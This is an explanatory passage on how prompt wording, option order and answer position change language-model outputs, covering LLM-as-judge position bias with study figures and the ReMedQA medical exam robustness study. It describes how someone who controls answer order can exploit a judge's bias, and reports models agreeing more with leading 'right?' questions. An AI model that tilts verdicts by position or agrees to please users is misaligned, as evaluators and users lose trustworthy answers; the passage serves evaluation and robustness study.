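The second and third questions determine which measure to use. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in each of four versions, but answers only 75% correctly in all four. If a person asks a question once, in a version that nobody selected, the chance of a right answer is 90%. But someone who wants the model to fail, and knows which versions it gets wrong, can get a wrong answer on 25% of the questions. The right-in-every-version rate is the measure to use when someone can choose the version this way. It also suits a system that receives the same question many times in different forms, if a single error is enough to cause harm.

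If the answers that change are mostly ones the model marks as uncertain, its operator can send the uncertain cases to a person. This worked fairly well for the medical image models described earlier. It would not work for a model like Qwen3 8B, whose confidence stayed high even when its answers often changed.

### A chat user who never sees option letters

Chat programs usually write a reply to a question instead of choosing from lettered options. A swing in accuracy caused by moving the right answer from A to D is therefore weak evidence about those replies. The swing may come from a tendency to choose certain letters, which doesn't affect a reply when there are no letters to choose from.

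In Parikh's tests with everyday decisions, such as naming a cat, models agreed far more often when the question ended in "maybe?" than when it ended in "right?". For a chat user, this is more worrying than a much larger swing between option letters, because the user's wording varies with every request. The wording also pushes the answer in one direction, even though nobody set out to exploit it.

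How much this matters depends on the question. A user who asks for ten restaurant ideas can ignore a bad one, but a user who asks whether two medicines are safe together may act on a single reply, unaware that another wording would have produced a different answer. Asking again in different words in a new conversation may expose the inconsistency, but two matching replies can still both be wrong.

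Option order can also affect chat users indirectly, because some companies use a model to route requests or choose tools from a list of options. Users never see this list, but the company that built the system should test whether reordering it changes the model's choice.

### A model that judges two candidates

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers, written by other models or by people, is better. Changes in the order of the answers are unavoidable in real use, because one answer has to come first, and whoever sets up the comparison can choose which.

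Whether the error consistently favors one direction matters a lot. Suppose a judge compares many pairs of evenly matched candidates in both orders, and its choice flips on 20% of the pairs.

| How the flips fall | Candidate wins when shown first | Candidate wins when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| All favour the first position | 60% | 40% |
| Half favour each position | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, someone who controls the order can raise a candidate's chance from 40% to 60%. In the second row, the judge is just as inconsistent, but controlling the order brings no advantage.

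The same arithmetic links two common measures. Let f₁ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first position in both orders, and f₂ the share on which it picks the second position both times. If there are no ties, the flip rate is f₁ + f₂, and the first position wins

0.5 + (f₁ − f₂)/2

of all verdicts. The distance of this figure from 0.5 is the judge's position bias, so it can be at most half the flip rate.

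*BayesJudge* (2026) shows how much judges differ. It examined three models that compared summaries in both orders, and it sorted the cases where the order affected the result.

| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times | Other inconsistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to prefer whichever summary was shown second. The order decided DeepSeek V4 Flash's choice far less often, and those choices were split more evenly between the first and second summaries.

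The direction of the position bias can depend on the task. GPT-4o mini favoured the second position here, but on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it gave most of its votes to the answer shown first. That test was small, but it suggests that a tester cannot apply a correction from one task to another.

In the largest recent study, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, which compares chat replies, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Among the frontier models, it was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4.

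The smaller differences are hard to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 0.057 but a flip rate of only 7.7%. Under the formula, bias can't exceed half the flip rate, which here is 0.0385. Ties are a likely reason for the discrepancy, because a judge that declares many ties picks the first position in less than half of its verdicts even if it favors neither position.

Norman and colleagues also found that repeating the same comparison does not expose a directed bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, but its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent (0.992, where 1 is perfect) when the order of the answers stayed the same. A judge that always picks the first answer would also give the same verdict every time.

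Flips were more common on harder material. The median flip rate of the 16 judges tested was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench, at little more than half their MT-Bench rates. Both chose the better answer in about 96% of the JudgeBench pairs, and models that accurate cannot flip often. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may differ for judges that reason first.

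According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality. That limits the harm when either choice would be acceptable. But the bias still matters in a contest with one prize, where close comparisons decide the winner, and on JudgeBench, where a judge that changes its choice when the answers swap positions has chosen the worse answer at least once.

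The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does. Swapping the order failed to reverse Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdict on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs, and the older Llama 3 8B's on 76.2%. The tester can count each disagreement as a tie or send it to a person. With a 17% flip rate, about one pair in six would need this. The method doubles the number of judgments, but a candidate no longer gains anything from its position.

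Randomising the order takes less compute. It stops anyone from exploiting the bias and is often good enough for ranking models over thousands of comparisons, where the advantage from order averages out. But a job applicant or student who gets only one verdict could still lose because of the order drawn.

Another method estimates the bias and subtracts it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, each candidate has a quality score. Adding a term for order gives

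log(odds that the first candidate wins) = quality of first − quality of second + order effect.

The model can separate the order effect from quality only if the candidates appear in varied orders. *DIAL* (2026) develops this approach for several judges, then combines their results with a limited number of human comparisons. It notes that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so estimating a single order effect for each judge could still leave some bias.

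A directed position bias is a good reason to distrust a judge that sees each pair once, in an order that someone can choose. The same judge may be usable if it sees both orders and a person decides the pairs where its two verdicts disagree.

### Medical exams in seven forms

Medicine is where an unreliable answer could do the most harm. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, took 3,154 questions from medical exams and gave them to 11 models in seven forms:

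1. the standard question with four options
2. the right option always at D
3. no labels
4. Roman numerals as labels
5. an instruction to pick the three wrong options
6. the right option replaced by "None of the provided options"
7. no options, so that the model has to write its own answer

The two main measures are ReAcc and ReCon. ReAcc is the right-in-every-version rate, the share of questions answered correctly in all seven forms. ReCon is the share answered the same way in all seven, right or wrong. The table shows accuracy on two of the forms, and ReAcc with and without the sixth form, all averaged over the three exam collections. Med42 and MedGemma are medical versions of the models listed below them.

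| Model | Standard exam | "None" is right | ReAcc, seven forms | ReAcc without "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.6% | 64.1% | 58.0% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 55.2% | 45.6% | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 42.0% | 35.8% | 60.6% |
| Med42 8B | 65.4% | 29.4% | 12.9% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6% | 30.1% | 8.9% | 19.3% |
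| MedGemma 4B | 64.6% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 15.0% | 6.3% | 20.8% |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that high exam accuracy hides low reliability. But nearly half of GPT-5 mini's fall from 90.6% to 58.0% comes from one form, the hardest of the seven. The model was right 64.1% of the time in that form, so it could not have been right in all seven more often than that. Without that form, its ReAcc rises from 58.0% to 72.4% and its ReCon from 62.8% to 82.7%.

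Only the first four of the seven forms differ in ways that leave the content unchanged, although Cocchieri and colleagues describe all seven as equivalent in meaning. The fifth reverses the task, the sixth removes the right answer, and the seventh removes all the options. A change in the result on these last three may therefore reflect a different or harder task.

Their conclusion that medical models were no more robust than general ones also depends on the sixth form. When they left out this "None" form, all three medical models had a higher ReAcc than the general models they came from. They suggest that medical training may teach a model to assume that one of the listed answers is right.

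Scoring may explain part of the remaining inconsistency. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell by about ten points with Roman numerals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed the same. Of the 109 biology questions, GPT-5 mini answered 108 correctly when the correct option was at D and 94 correctly with Roman numerals. At least 14 results changed, so its scored answers can have matched on at most 87% of the questions. But its reported ReCon for biology, over all the forms except "None", is 93.5%. Both figures could be correct if the program marked unreadable replies wrong but left them out of ReCon. Some of the apparent errors would then be replies the program couldn't read.

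The study also ran each form only once, so it didn't measure how much accuracy varies between identical runs. It gave the reasoning models only a small or medium reasoning budget, and a larger one might have made them more accurate and more consistent.

For clinical use, the two most informative forms change the content. Doctors and patients rarely supply four options with one guaranteed to be right, so the written-answer form is closer to real questions, and GPT-5 mini got 85.8% of those right. The "None" form resembles a doctor asking which of three suspected diseases a patient has when the answer is a fourth. GPT-5 mini got more than a third of these questions wrong, although part of that may come from an exam habit of avoiding "none" as an answer. A hospital that plans to give a model shortlists of diagnoses has good reason to test for this failure first.

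By contrast, clinicians don't relabel diagnoses with Roman numerals, so a drop in accuracy after that change is weak evidence about patient care. A better reason to distrust the standard scores is that GPT-5 mini chose the right answer 45.8% of the time when the researchers showed it only the options, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of its exam accuracy may therefore come from clues in the options or from memory, neither of which would help with a new patient.

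ReMedQA does not measure how often a model would harm a patient. It includes no clinical tasks such as summarising records, and it does not distinguish dangerous errors from minor ones. Cocchieri and colleagues say that a reliable physician reaches the same conclusion when the information comes in a slightly different form, but they did not test physicians on the seven forms. A hospital deciding whether to use a model would need to compare it with physicians on the questions its own staff ask, with their usual ways of checking an answer.
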